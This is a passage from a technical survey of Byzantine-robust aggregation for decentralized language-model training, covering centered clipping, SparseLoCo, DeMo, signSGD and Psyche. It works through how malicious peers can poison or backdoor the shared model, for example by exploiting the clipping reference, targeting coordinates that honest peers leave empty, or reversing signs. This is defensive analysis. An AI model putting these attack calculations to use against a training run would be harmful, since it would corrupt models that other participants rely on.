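Ordinary training without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%. On MNIST, with one malicious worker among 11 and the most uneven split of the data, accuracy was close to 15% without clipping and above 85% with ARC. When the workers had fairly similar data and there were few attackers, ARC made almost no difference.

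Fixed limits were unreliable in the same study. With 15 workers and uneven data, a limit of 2 worked best of the four tested when three workers were malicious, but accuracy fell below 50% with a fourth malicious worker. The most uneven data split needed a limit of 20 instead. One limit worked against sign flipping, but training collapsed with the same limit under label flipping, where malicious workers train on wrong labels. ARC matched or beat the best fixed limit in every configuration.

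Allouah and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the gain, but it applies only when the number of attackers is just below the point where every method fails. With n = 20, the theorem's constants make that range less than 0.016 of a peer wide, so it is of little use for small groups. The experiments are better evidence, but their workers exchanged gradients at every step. ARC's limit would adjust automatically to the inner learning rate and H, which suits pseudo-gradients. However, ARC measures whole vectors, so it would need a separate limit for each layer to catch the attack on the embedding table.

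### Centered clipping and its reference point

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed centered clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). The method relies on honest updates changing slowly, so that the last combined update is a good guess at the next one. Clipping around that guess allows a small τ without cutting much from honest updates. Workers also send momentum instead of raw gradients, to make successive updates more alike.

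*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) restates the convergence result. After T exchanges, the average squared gradient is of the order √(σ²/T · (1 + b)/n), where σ² is the noise in one worker's gradient and b is the number of attackers among the n workers. With four attackers among 20 workers, this is about 2.2 times the value without attackers, and it still falls towards zero as training continues. The formula has no term for differences between workers' data.

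The result depends on v. In an example with 20 peers, a single parameter and τ = 0.5, 16 honest peers send 1 and 4 malicious peers send whatever value does the most harm.

| Reference v | Honest values after clipping | Malicious values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |

With a good reference, the attack shrinks the combined update by 10%. If an earlier bad round has left the reference at −1, the combined update points the wrong way even though 16 of the 20 peers sent correct updates. Each result becomes the next round's reference, and the following rounds give −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. The model therefore moves the wrong way for three rounds, or 1,500 inner steps per peer at H = 500.

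*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this dependence. Earlier attacks start from the current honest average. When centered clipping pulls such a vector back towards v, the previous combined update, part of what remains is the honest change since the last round, and the malicious part shrinks. The new attack starts from v and adds a vector roughly perpendicular to it. Clipping limits only the distance from v, so the attacker can use all of the allowed distance for the malicious part. Because momentum makes v turn slowly, the added vector points in almost the same direction every round, and the small errors accumulate.

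In a test with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, the attack reduced accuracy under centered clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data and used the momentum setting recommended in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell by 40%. Without an attack-specific check, the malicious vectors looked more trustworthy than the honest ones because they were closer in direction to the reference. With worker momentum of 0.9 and τ = 0.1, their average cosine similarity to the reference was 0.77, compared with 0.2 for the honest vectors.

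The two teams also disagree about how sensitive centered clipping is to τ. Karimireddy and colleagues tried 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and called the method very stable. Özfatura and colleagues found it more prone to diverge at τ = 10 and above. With τ = 0.1, local momentum and different data on each client, it failed to learn CIFAR-10 even without an attack. The original stability test used no momentum, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but an operator can't assume that centered clipping will work at any τ.

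Their repair, sequential centered clipping, makes the reference harder to predict:

1. Sort the clients by cosine with the reference and divide the sorted list into clusters.
2. Form small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster.
3. Average the first group, clip that average around the reference, and use the result as the reference for the next group.
4. Continue through all groups. The last result is the combined update.

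In their tests, accuracy rose under every attack and came close to the attack-free level with momentum of 0.9. They concede that, under ALIE, several malicious clients can end up in one group. The algorithm as written has another drawback for runs with few peers. If τ is large enough that no group average is clipped, the output is the average of the last group, and the other peers' contributions are lost. *DP-BREM*, published a year later, still clips around the previous aggregate.

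Centered clipping would be hard to use well in DiLoCo. The attacker always knows the center v, because every peer needs the combined update to compute the next shared model. The last aggregate may also be a poor estimate of the next one, because peers take hundreds of inner steps on new data between aggregations. The outer momentum buffer is smoother, but at μ = 0.9 it settles at ten times a steady pseudo-gradient, so the operator would have to multiply it by 0.1 before using it as v.

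### Clipping the change in a gradient

Limiting how much gradients can change between rounds can also help when each round samples only some of the peers and attackers occasionally form a majority by chance. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues propose this in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023). Workers report the change in their gradient between two successive models. The server clips these changes, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient. If the loss is smooth, an honest worker's gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the model has moved. The server can therefore set a small limit when the model moves little, which restricts the damage that even a malicious majority can do in one round.

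That argument weakens quickly with many local steps. Suppose a peer takes H plain gradient steps on the same batches from two starting points a distance D apart. The resulting pseudo-gradients can differ by as much as

((1 + γL)^H − 1) · D, or roughly (e^(γHL) − 1) · D

At γHL = 1/16, the largest value that the 2024 theorem on local steps allows, the bound is 0.065 · D. At γHL = 10 it is about 22,000 · D, which is far too loose to restrain anyone. The peer would also have to run all H steps twice, doubling the compute needed for training, to reduce the need for trust.

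## Aggregating sparsified updates in SparseLoCo

Limiting an update's length does not control which parameters the update changes. In DiLoCo, every peer sends a value for every parameter, so a malicious value is always aggregated with honest ones. A SparseLoCo peer chooses a small share of the parameters and sends values only for those. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues designed the method to save traffic (*Communication Efficient LLM Pre-Training with SparseLoCo*, 2025), but letting peers choose the parameters also affects how well robust aggregation rules work.

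### From pseudo-gradient to message

With the settings that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B, peer i does the following after its H = 30 inner steps.

1. It adds its pseudo-gradient to a decayed buffer of earlier leftovers: aᵢ = 0.95 · eᵢ + Δᵢ.
2. It divides aᵢ into blocks of 4,096 entries (squares of 64 by 64 in a weight matrix), keeps the 64 largest entries of each block by absolute value and sets the rest to zero.
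3. It rounds each kept entry to two bits, which gives the message mᵢ.
4. It uploads mᵢ, using 12 bits for the position of each entry and two for its value.
5. It stores the remainder, including the rounding errors, for the next round: eᵢ ← aᵢ − mᵢ.
6. It downloads the selected messages, averages them with a zero wherever a peer sent nothing, and subtracts α times the average from the shared model. The outer learning rate α was 1 for most of the run and 0.65 late in training.

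The 64 entries kept from a block take up 112 bytes, while the full block of 4,096 four-byte numbers would take up about 146 times as much. A message for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes.

The buffer, known as error feedback, lets small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. Suppose an entry changes by one unit every round and must reach 10 units to rank among the 64 largest in its block. After 14 rounds the accumulated value is 10.2 units, and the peer sends a single value covering 420 inner steps. The value would be 14 units without the decay, which discards about a quarter of the change. An entry that changes by less than half a unit per round never reaches 10, because the accumulated value levels off at 20 times the change per round.

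The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum back, with each peer sending 3.12% of its entries, the loss rose from 2.70 to 3.39. Templar's *CCLoco*, which announced a forerunner of SparseLoCo, suggests that outer momentum reinforces leftover errors that the buffer is meant to correct.

### What robust rules return on sparse messages

A missing value means that the peer has nothing large enough to send yet, but a coordinate-wise median counts it as zero. With 20 peers, the median of a coordinate is nonzero only if at least ten of them send a value of the same sign. At Covenant-72B's density of 1.56%, 20 peers send an average of about 0.31 values per coordinate. If they choose coordinates independently, ten or more peers send the same one of the 72 billion coordinates in only about one round in 100, so the median of the whole update is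 exactly zero in almost every round.

The median can return zero even when all peers agree. Suppose all 20 peers have the entry from the example, each sends it every 14 rounds, and their timings have drifted apart. On average, 1.4 peers send it in any one round, so the median for that entry is always zero.

A trimmed mean has the same problem. If it is set to tolerate one attacker, it removes every value that is the only one of its sign at its coordinate. That includes the 74% of values sent at coordinates where no other worker sent one. If it is set to tolerate four attackers, a value can remain at a coordinate only if at least five workers sent one there, which happens at about one in 84,000 coordinates.

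Rules that compare whole vectors fail differently, because two messages with independently chosen entries are nearly perpendicular, however similar the pseudo-gradients behind them. Even if the messages agree on the sign of every shared entry, their cosine is about 0.016, and the relative spread of 19 honest messages is about 14. At that spread, the trimmed mean's bound for one attacker, κ = 0.35, would allow a squared error of almost five times the squared length of the honest average.

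Krum can even select an almost empty message. Honest messages of length 1 have a squared distance of about 2 from each other but only 1 from zero. With 20 peers and one assumed attacker, Krum sums the squared distances to 17 neighbours. An attacker who sends tiny values scores about 17 and each honest peer about 33, so Krum selects the attacker's message and the round's work is lost. Scaling short messages up to the median length would stop this attack.

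The geometric median returns a useful result but behaves much like the average. If 16 honest workers send mutually perpendicular messages of equal length, and four attackers all send the same message, perpendicular to the others and just as long, the attackers receive a weight of about 24%, compared with 20% under plain averaging. *BROADCAST* (2021) includes an algorithm of this type. Workers add their error buffer, compress the result and send it, and the server takes the geometric median of the compressed messages.

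Longer rounds change these figures because the best density rises with H. The table shows the density with the lowest loss among those Sarfi and colleagues list for a 512-million-parameter model with eight peers. The last two columns are calculations for 20 peers that choose independently.

| H | Density with the lowest loss | Values per coordinate | Coordinates with ten or more senders |
|---|---|---|---|
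| 15 | 3.12% | 0.6 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 50 | 12.5% (tied with 25%) | 2.5 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 100 | 25% | 5 | 1.4% |
| 250 | 50% | 10 | 59% |

Exchanging updates less often therefore makes coordinate-wise rules more workable, but only if the operator accepts more traffic per round. A density of 25% means sending 16 times as many values as in Covenant-72B. The best density may also fall as peers are added, and at H = 50 it was 6.25% with 32 peers.

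### When honest choices overlap

Honest peers tend to send the same coordinates, because they train the same model on similar text and the same parameters tend to change most. If each of 20 peers sends a popular coordinate with probability 0.3, at least ten send it in 5% of rounds. This rises to 59% at a probability of 0.5 and 98% at 0.7. The median would then update the most popular parameters and leave the others unchanged. Error feedback makes even these updates less likely, because a peer that has just sent a coordinate has almost nothing left over to send for it in the next round.

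Overlap also makes whole messages more alike. If two peers share a fraction s of their entries, with equal sizes and signs, the cosine similarity of their messages is s. The trimmed mean's guarantee against one attacker among 20 requires a cosine similarity of about 0.22, so about 22% of the peers' entries would have to coincide, 14 times as many as by chance. An operator can measure the overlap in a trial with only honest peers by counting how many peers send each coordinate.

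Taking the median only over the peers that sent a value keeps the honest entries, but an honest majority among 20 peers no longer guarantees an honest majority at each coordinate. If only one peer sends a value and that peer is malicious, its value becomes the median. Two malicious peers can set the median when only one honest peer sends a value. This method also changes the step size, because a lone value counts in full instead of for one twentieth, as it would in the average. The operator therefore has to multiply each median by the share of peers that sent a value. After that correction, a malicious peer that is the only one to send a value has the same influence as under averaging.

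The operator could also require a minimum number of senders for each coordinate. Nine senders would guarantee an honest majority against four attackers. But if participants chose coordinates independently at 1.56% density, only about one of the 72 billion coordinates would meet that requirement every two rounds.

### Coordinates that only attackers send

Plain averaging preserves honest peers' sparse updates, but it also lets a malicious group alter coordinates where no honest value opposes it. When 16 honest peers choose their coordinates independently, 78% of coordinates receive no honest value in a given round. Attackers who read the honest uploads before sending their own can target exactly these coordinates, and attackers who choose blindly will still usually pick one.

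A limit on total length does not prevent this. An honest message of length 1 has about 1.1 billion nonzero entries in 17.6 million blocks. If each block has its own scale for the two-bit values, an attacker can make all blocks but one almost zero and put nearly all the length into the 64 entries of that block, making each about 4,200 times as large as an honest entry. If four attackers choose the same entries, they move those parameters almost 17,000 times as far as a single honest value would.

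Every honest SparseLoCo message has 64 entries in every block, so peers can counter the attack simply by comparing lengths block by block and scaling down any block whose length exceeds the median for that position. An attacker who put nearly all of a block's length into one entry could then make that entry at most eight times as large as a typical honest one.

Coordination still helps the attackers after this correction. Sixteen perpendicular honest messages of length 1 sum to a vector of length √16 = 4. Four identical malicious messages also sum to length 4, so a fifth of the peers supply half of the squared length of the combined update. If the underlying pseudo-gradients have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, the sixteen dense updates would sum to length 11.7.

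The honest peers' updates accumulate over time because the peers send different parts of the same signal in different rounds. If each honest peer sends every coordinate once in 64 rounds, and they all agree on the signs, their total contribution reaches a length of 6.4. The attackers' contribution reaches 12.8 if they push the same 1.56% of coordinates in every round.

These figures leave out the honest peers' response. If the tampering makes the model worse, the honest peers' next inner steps start from the damaged parameters and tend to reverse the damage. These corrections build up in the honest peers' buffers until they are large enough to send, so they are applied late. The delay depends on how strongly the loss reacts to those parameters.

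### What error feedback does to filtering

A filter that compares directions relies on each message reflecting the peer's latest work, but in SparseLoCo that work is often a small part of the message. If a peer sends each entry once every 64 rounds and the entry changes steadily, the value it sends is about 19 times the latest change. An honest peer's message can therefore differ in direction from a reference computed from the current round alone, such as the gradient of a fresh batch.

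The buffers seem to be fairly similar across peers. Sarfi and colleagues tested a variant in which peers sent dense updates but removed the largest 25% of entries from their local momentum after each round. Over the first 20 rounds, the average cosine similarity between a local buffer and a global reference was at least 0.75. If that reference were the average of eight such buffers, two peers' buffers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A robust rule could work with that much agreement, but peers never transmit their buffers, and choosing only 64 entries per block hides most of the similarity.

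An honest peer that has just joined has an empty error-feedback buffer, so its first message can be up to 19 times shorter than those of established peers, or about three times shorter if the changes are mostly noise. A test for unusual length could wrongly flag this peer as having done no work. Message lengths can also change early in a run. Sarfi and colleagues switch error feedback off for the first 5% of rounds because this slightly improved the loss, and messages should grow once the buffers start to fill.

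Wrongly rejecting a peer does more harm in SparseLoCo than in DiLoCo, because the peer subtracts its message from the buffer in step 5, before it knows whether the validator will select it. In the earlier example, a rejected peer loses 14 rounds of accumulated change at that entry and needs another 14 to rebuild it. Wrongful rejections could happen often, since Covenant-72B left out about 31% of submissions, some of which may have been honest.

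A peer could avoid the loss by keeping a copy of its message until the validator announces its selection, then adding the copy back to its buffer if it was left out. The copy takes only 2 gigabytes, but the published algorithm doesn't include this step. The same fix would work for a coordinate-wise rule, since every peer can compute which of its entries the rule discarded. Peers would then keep sending the same large entries, so the median might eventually have enough senders, though this needs testing.

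*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes PULSELoCo, a reinforcement learning method that also keeps a buffer of unsent changes. Filtering would therefore face the same problem with old changes left in the buffer. PULSELoCo's peers send only entries large enough to change a parameter stored in 16 bits, while the outer optimizer keeps its momentum. The number of entries sent could vary between honest peers, so an operator could not rely on the fixed budget of 64 per block.

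### Filtering before and after decompression

The distances between messages are the same whether or not the missing entries are filled with zeros, so filling them in doesn't improve a filter. Peers can compute these distances faster from the short lists of positions and values. Decompression helps only if it reconstructs what a peer would have sent without compression.

In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, the paper on double momentum, Li and colleagues do this with a running estimate for each worker. Their method, Byz-DM21, works as follows:

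1. Each worker smooths its gradients twice with momentum, which gives a vector uᵢ.
2. It compresses the difference between uᵢ and its current estimate gᵢ, and sends the result cᵢ.
3. The worker and the server both update the estimate: gᵢ ← gᵢ + cᵢ.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the dense estimates g₁ to gₙ.

A missing entry now leaves the estimate unchanged instead of counting as zero, so the median has a value from every worker at every coordinate. However, storing the estimates for 20 peers and 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes 2.9 terabytes of memory. Covenant-72B has no central server to hold them, so every peer would need a copy. Each round refreshes only 1.56% of an estimate's entries, so the estimates could also be dozens of rounds out of date, which matters more when each round contains 30 inner steps.

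*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) avoids the gaps by having all workers send the same coordinates. At each step of its method, RoSDHB, the server draws k random coordinates and every worker sends its gradient at those positions. The server multiplies the values by d/k to keep the estimate correct on average, uses them to update a momentum vector for each worker, and applies a robust rule to these vectors.

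When workers share the random choice of which entries to keep, identical gradients give identical messages. If each worker instead keeps a different random 64th of its gradient, the squared error of one message is about 63 times the squared length of the gradient, so honest workers would look very different from one another even if their gradients were identical.

A shared choice also removes the need to transmit positions, which account for 12 of SparseLoCo's 14 bits per value, so peers could send seven times as many values for the same traffic. But random entries are much less useful than the largest ones. In Sarfi and colleagues' comparison, random selection gave a loss of 2.93 at 6.25% density, while selecting the largest entries gave 2.74 at 1.56%.

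### Proofs for robust compressed training

Work on combining compression with Byzantine robustness dates back to at least 2019, when *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* proved guarantees for arbitrary Byzantine workers. Gupta and colleagues note that this line of work filters messages by their norm and assumes that extreme gradients are rare. Later proofs drop that assumption but differ in which compressors they allow.

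An unbiased compressor is correct on average, like random selection with rescaling. Keeping the largest entries is biased, because the small ones are always missing. Proofs for biased compressors usually require

‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − a) · ‖x‖²

on average, where C(x) is the compressed version of x and a is between 0 and 1. Keeping the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries satisfies this with a = 1/64 before rounding, since those entries always hold at least a 64th of the squared length.

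The table follows the comparison by Li and colleagues and leaves out constant factors. It assumes that the difference between workers' data, ζ², is bounded. The last column gives the squared gradient that may remain after training.

| Method | Allows biased top-k | Gradient computation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA (2023) | no | occasionally on all local data | κζ²/p |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE (2024) | no | occasionally on all local data | κζ² |
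| Byz-EF21 (2024) | yes | always on all local data | (κ + √κ)ζ² |
| Byz-DM21 (2026) | yes | on small batches | κζ² |

In Byz-VR-MARINA, workers send a complete uncompressed gradient with probability p at each step and compressed changes otherwise. For a 72-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, one uncompressed message would take almost three hours to upload at the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assume. *BROADCAST*, which uses unbiased compression, has a proof only for strongly convex losses, and its remaining error grows with compression, becoming 64 times larger when workers randomly keep one entry in 64.

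Byz-DM21 comes closest to what SparseLoCo needs. When workers compute exact gradients, the number of exchanges in its bound grows as 1/a, a 64-fold increase at Covenant-72B's density. Compression doesn't affect the slowest-shrinking term of the bound when gradients are noisy. Byz-VR-DM21, a variance-reduced variant, needs on the order of 1/ε³ exchanges instead of 1/ε⁴ to reduce the gradient norm to ε.

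The theorems permit only very small step sizes. With a trimmed mean and one attacker among 20, Byz-DM21's theorem allows at most about 1/(7,600 · L) at a = 1/64, where L is the smoothness constant. The RoSDHB theorem allows about 1/(1.5 million · L) at the same density. At that step size, RoSDHB's momentum would average over roughly 120,000 exchanges. Covenant-72B, with an average of 16.9 contributing peers, processed its 1.1 trillion tokens in only about 5,500 rounds. The step-size limits come from worst-case proofs, so larger steps would not necessarily fail.

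The experiments are small. In their main test, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the standard a9a dataset, with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and 10% of entries kept. Both versions of their method converged quickly under sign flipping, label flipping, inner-product manipulation and ALIE, while Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated. Gupta and colleagues report that RoSDHB was more robust than Byz-DASHA-PAGE on image classification and needed less communication.

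None of these methods includes local steps, since each message contains gradient information from a single shared model. Allouah and colleagues' 2024 theorem covers many local steps but not compression. According to Sarfi and colleagues, Qsparse-local-SGD (2019) is one of the few methods that combine local steps with error feedback. Its analysis does not cover adaptive optimizers such as AdamW. Malinovskii's *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) treats compression with local steps in one chapter and Byzantine robustness in another, and lists realistic Byzantine robustness as future work.

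A combined proof would probably be harder when clients' data differ. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that error feedback converges more slowly in this case, and that the slowdown comes from the method itself, not from a weakness in the proofs.

### Sparsification as a defence

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) uses sparsification to protect training from attackers rather than to reduce communication. Each device sends a dense update, which the system clips to a maximum norm. The server averages the updates and adds the result to its own error buffer. It then applies only the buffer's k largest entries to the model and removes them from the buffer. An attacker who wants to change coordinates that honest devices barely update must make their entries in the buffer large enough to rank among the top k.

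The paper limits how far an attack can move the final model. Let Λ be the sum of all learning rates, ρ the attackers' largest possible contribution per round, and q a limit on how strongly a movement of the model can change any one gradient entry. Without sparsification, the distance is at most

Λ · (1 + q · d)^Λ · ρ

With sparsification, 2k replaces d in the bound and ρ + 2δ replaces ρ, where δ bounds what the server leaves out of a round's update. At 1.56% density, 2k is 32 times smaller than d, but δ is large because the server leaves out most entries. The bound is also loose, since it allows a distance of about 55,000 times (ρ + 2δ) when d = 7 million, q = 1/4 and Λ = 1.

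Panda and colleagues tested the defence on models with 6 to 40 million parameters. It reduced the attack's success by over 97% on FEMNIST and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point across the benchmarks. They focused mainly on targeted attacks that change a model's answers on chosen inputs, and attackers controlled 1% or 2% of the devices in the main tests.

The result doesn't apply to SparseLoCo, because each peer selects entries before averaging. A malicious peer can place 64 entries per block in its message, whatever the others send. Averaging before selecting, as SparseFed does, would require dense uploads, although Panda and colleagues also tested a version that approximates the selection with a Count Sketch.

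Adding a second top-k step after SparseLoCo's average could give attackers more influence. If honest peers rarely choose the same coordinates, most honest entries in the average come from one peer and have a weight of one twentieth. Four attackers who agree on their coordinates have a combined weight of four twentieths there, so the second top-k step would favour their entries over the honest ones.

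## Aggregating momentum components and signs in DeMo and DisTrO

In SparseLoCo, each peer trains locally for many steps and then chooses individual parameters to send. DeMo's peers instead choose wave-like patterns that each cover thousands of parameters, and they exchange them at every training step. DeMo therefore reduces traffic only through compression, while DiLoCo reduces it by exchanging rarely. DeMo also keeps only the sign of the combined update, which limits some attacks but helps others.

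### One training step in DeMo

With the settings that Peng and colleagues use most, a step runs as follows.

1. Peer i computes a gradient Gᵢ at the shared parameters and adds it to its own momentum: Mᵢ ← 0.999 · Mᵢ + Gᵢ.
2. It cuts the momentum of each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites the 4,096 entries as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, or components.
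3. It keeps the k largest components of each block, with k between 1 and 32, and sends their values and positions.
4. It transforms the selected components back into parameter values and subtracts α times the result from its momentum, with α between 0.2 and 1. What it did not send stays in the momentum, which serves as the error-feedback buffer.
5. Every peer collects all the messages, averages them and applies the inverse transform to get a combined momentum M̄.
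6. Every peer updates its parameters: θ ← θ − η · (sign(M̄) + λθ), where η is here the learning rate of a single step and λ is a small weight decay.

Peng and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens at about 4.2 million tokens per step, so the workers exchanged messages about 24,000 times, compared with 128 times for the original DiLoCo workers. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model with k = 32, each processor sent 110 megabytes per step instead of 2.4 gigabytes. On a 300-million-parameter model with eight workers, DeMo reached lower perplexity than DiLoCo at similar compression.

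Two features of this design help a defender. All peers compute their gradients at nearly the same parameters, so there is almost no client drift. Each peer also receives every message separately, so it could apply a robust aggregation rule, although the amount it downloads grows with the number of peers.

DeMo's transform makes it harder to attack a single parameter. One component changes all 4,096 parameters of its block, each by at most 1/32 of the component's value. With 32 components, an attacker can put at most 18% of a block's norm on one parameter, about 11 times the typical share, whereas in SparseLoCo the attacker could put nearly all of it there. Components from honest workers also change almost every parameter, so DeMo has few of the coordinates that honest workers leave unchanged and that an attacker could control alone in SparseLoCo.

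Peers still leave some component positions empty, and the effect depends on how the values are averaged. The main text of the DeMo paper divides each component's sum by the number of workers, while the algorithm in its convergence proof divides by the number of workers that sent that component. Suppose 14 honest peers send one component with value 1, and a malicious peer sends a different one with value 1. Dividing by all 15 peers gives 14/15 and 1/15. Dividing by the number of senders gives 1 for both, so the malicious peer's component enters the inverse transform as strongly as the one sent by 14 peers. An open run should therefore divide by the total number of peers.

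### What the sign does to one parameter

Because the update uses only the sign, each parameter moves by the learning rate η per step, apart from weight decay, no matter how large the messages are, so a huge message cannot destabilize the model in one step. But this limits only the change per step. At η = 0.0004, an attacker that controls the sign of a parameter's update can move that parameter from 0.02 to zero in 50 steps.

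Taking the sign also gives every parameter the same step size, however strongly the peers agree. The next table shows one parameter with 15 peers, 14 of them honest. The values are the peers' contributions after the inverse transform, in arbitrary units. The last column shows the result if each peer instead had one vote, plus or minus.

| Honest values | Malicious value | Sum | Sign of the average | Majority vote |
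|---|---|---|---|---|
| fourteen of +1 | −1 | +13 | + | + (14 to 1) |
| fourteen of +1 | −20 | −6 | − | + (14 to 1) |
| eight of +1, six of −1 | −3 | −1 | − | + (8 to 7) |
| one of +20, thirteen of −1 | −1 | +6 | + | − (14 to 1) |

In the third row, the honest peers' values nearly cancel, and their average is only +0.14. The attacker changes the average of all 15 peers to −0.07. The parameter would barely move without the sign step, but taking the sign moves it a full step in the wrong direction, as far as if all 15 peers agreed.

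As the second row shows, taking the sign at the end doesn't by itself stop one peer from outweighing the rest, because the peers add up the values first.

### Normalization before the sign

Lidin and colleagues therefore scaled every message to the same norm in their 1.2-billion-parameter DeMo run. They could do this before decoding because the DCT preserves norms, so peers need to run the inverse transform only once, on the averaged message.

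The following estimate of how much one malicious peer can do after normalization is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose 14 honest messages and one malicious message all have length 1, the attacker knows the sum of the honest messages, and the values in that sum follow a normal distribution. The attacker does the most harm by reversing the sign of the sum at the parameters where it is closest to zero, because those reversals use the least of the malicious message's length. In the table, progress is how far the update moves the model in the direction of the honest sum.

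| Cosine between honest messages | Signs reversed | Progress lost with the sign | Progress lost without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 24% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 11% | 10% |

One peer in 15 could reverse a quarter to a half of all signs, but these would be the signs that matter least to the honest peers. The loss of progress is only somewhat larger than it would be without taking the sign. The reversed signs might be more useful for planting a backdoor, since an attacker could hide it in parameters that honest training hardly uses.

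These are upper limits, because a DeMo attacker sends only k components per block and can't choose every parameter's value exactly. A malicious message unrelated to the honest ones would reverse about 8%, 6% and 3% of the signs at the three cosines. However, an attacker can concentrate its message's length in a few blocks and control most of the signs there, unless the run limits each block separately, as with SparseLoCo.

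Lidin and colleagues observed that normalization reduced the impact of Byzantine peers, but no controlled attack test supports this. Their simulations included one peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round instead of 400,000 and another that had fallen three rounds behind. Neither peer was malicious, and they used both to test the scoring system, not the aggregation.

Taking the sign also helps validators in that run detect peers that have fallen behind. Each round moves a parameter by one learning rate, so a validator can estimate how many steps behind a peer is by comparing a few of the peer's parameters with its own. It penalizes peers it estimates to be more than three steps behind. This catches stale or faulty copies of the model, but an attacker can keep a correct copy and still send a harmful update.

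### When a majority vote is safe

SignSGD with majority vote is an older method that also takes a sign as its last step, but each worker sends only the signs of its gradient. The server counts these signs for each parameter, giving each worker one vote. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, prove that training converges when fewer than half of the workers are malicious. Besides the usual assumptions of a smooth loss and noise of limited variance, their theorem requires the following.

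- Each attacker may only multiply its own gradient estimate by factors that it chose before seeing the estimate. It may reverse or randomize its signs, for example, but not react to what others send.
- The noise in each gradient entry has a single peak and is symmetric around the true value.
- Each worker's batch size equals the planned number of steps.
- Workers use neither momentum nor weight decay.

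The second condition excludes cases like the last row of the 15-peer table, where the vote gives the wrong sign even without an attack. In the paper's example, an entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 4.1, but it is negative 90% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues checked three weights of an image classifier and found that their noise was close to symmetric.

The first condition matters more for security. An attacker that reverses its own noisy estimate will often vote correctly by accident on a parameter where the signal is weak. A group of attackers that knows the true gradient can vote wrongly every time. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analyse such a group. If an honest worker gets the sign right with probability p, their theorem allows a malicious share of less than

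1 − 1/(2p)

This is the point where the honest workers' correct votes, (1 − share) · p, fall to half of all votes. For 15 peers, it gives:

| Honest peers' accuracy p | Largest malicious share | Attackers among 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.53 | 6% | 0 |

With normally distributed noise ten times as large as the true gradient, p is only 0.54, so only one attacker can be tolerated. Weak signals are common late in training. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier, every gradient entry had fallen below about 1.15 times its noise by roughly the fortieth pass over the data.

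Larger batches raise p, and experiments by Mengoli and colleagues show the effect. They trained a small network on MNIST with 27 workers. The malicious workers pooled their own gradients to estimate the true signs, then voted for the opposite signs. With a batch size of 64, training failed when more than a third of the workers were malicious. When 48% were malicious, training failed with a batch size of 256 but worked with 512. The researchers ran each setting only once, and they warn that the security of signSGD in very large models remains unstudied.

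Neither theorem covers DeMo. Its peers send values rather than votes, so one peer can count for more than one vote, and they send only selected components of their momentum. A receiver could limit every peer to one vote per parameter by applying the inverse transform to each message separately and then taking a vote on the signs. But each message contains at most 32 of a block's 4,096 components, so its sign at a typical parameter may be correct only slightly more often than chance. Then p would be close to one half, and the vote would tolerate almost no attackers.

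### What Nous Research has published about DisTrO

In a preliminary report, Quesnelle, Rolnick and colleagues present DisTrO as a family of optimizers that cuts communication by four to five orders of magnitude "without relying on amortized analysis". Unlike DiLoCo, DisTrO does not achieve its saving by spreading one large exchange over many steps. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, puts the reduction at three to four orders of magnitude and describes DeMo as the original research idea behind DisTrO. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes the Psyche network, refers readers to the DeMo paper for the full algorithm.

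Psyche adds an option to send only the sign and position of each selected component. Nous Research introduced it to make messages more than three times smaller, but it should also normalize them. Every component has size 1, so all clients' messages have the same norm in each block. This holds only if the receiving clients reject messages that contain too many components or list the same position twice. The published description doesn't discuss this effect on security.

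Psyche's clients also start training on the next step while they exchange results from the previous one. They produce a result in one step, check in the next step whether it has arrived, and apply it in the step after that. This leaves about one training step to catch a bad result before clients apply it.

Nous Research describes checks for two problems. The first is whether clients deliver their results at all. Some clients act as witnesses and record the results they receive in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item is in a set, with occasional false positives. A coordinator program on the Solana blockchain collects these records and removes clients that others report as unresponsive. A malicious result that arrives on time would pass these delivery checks.

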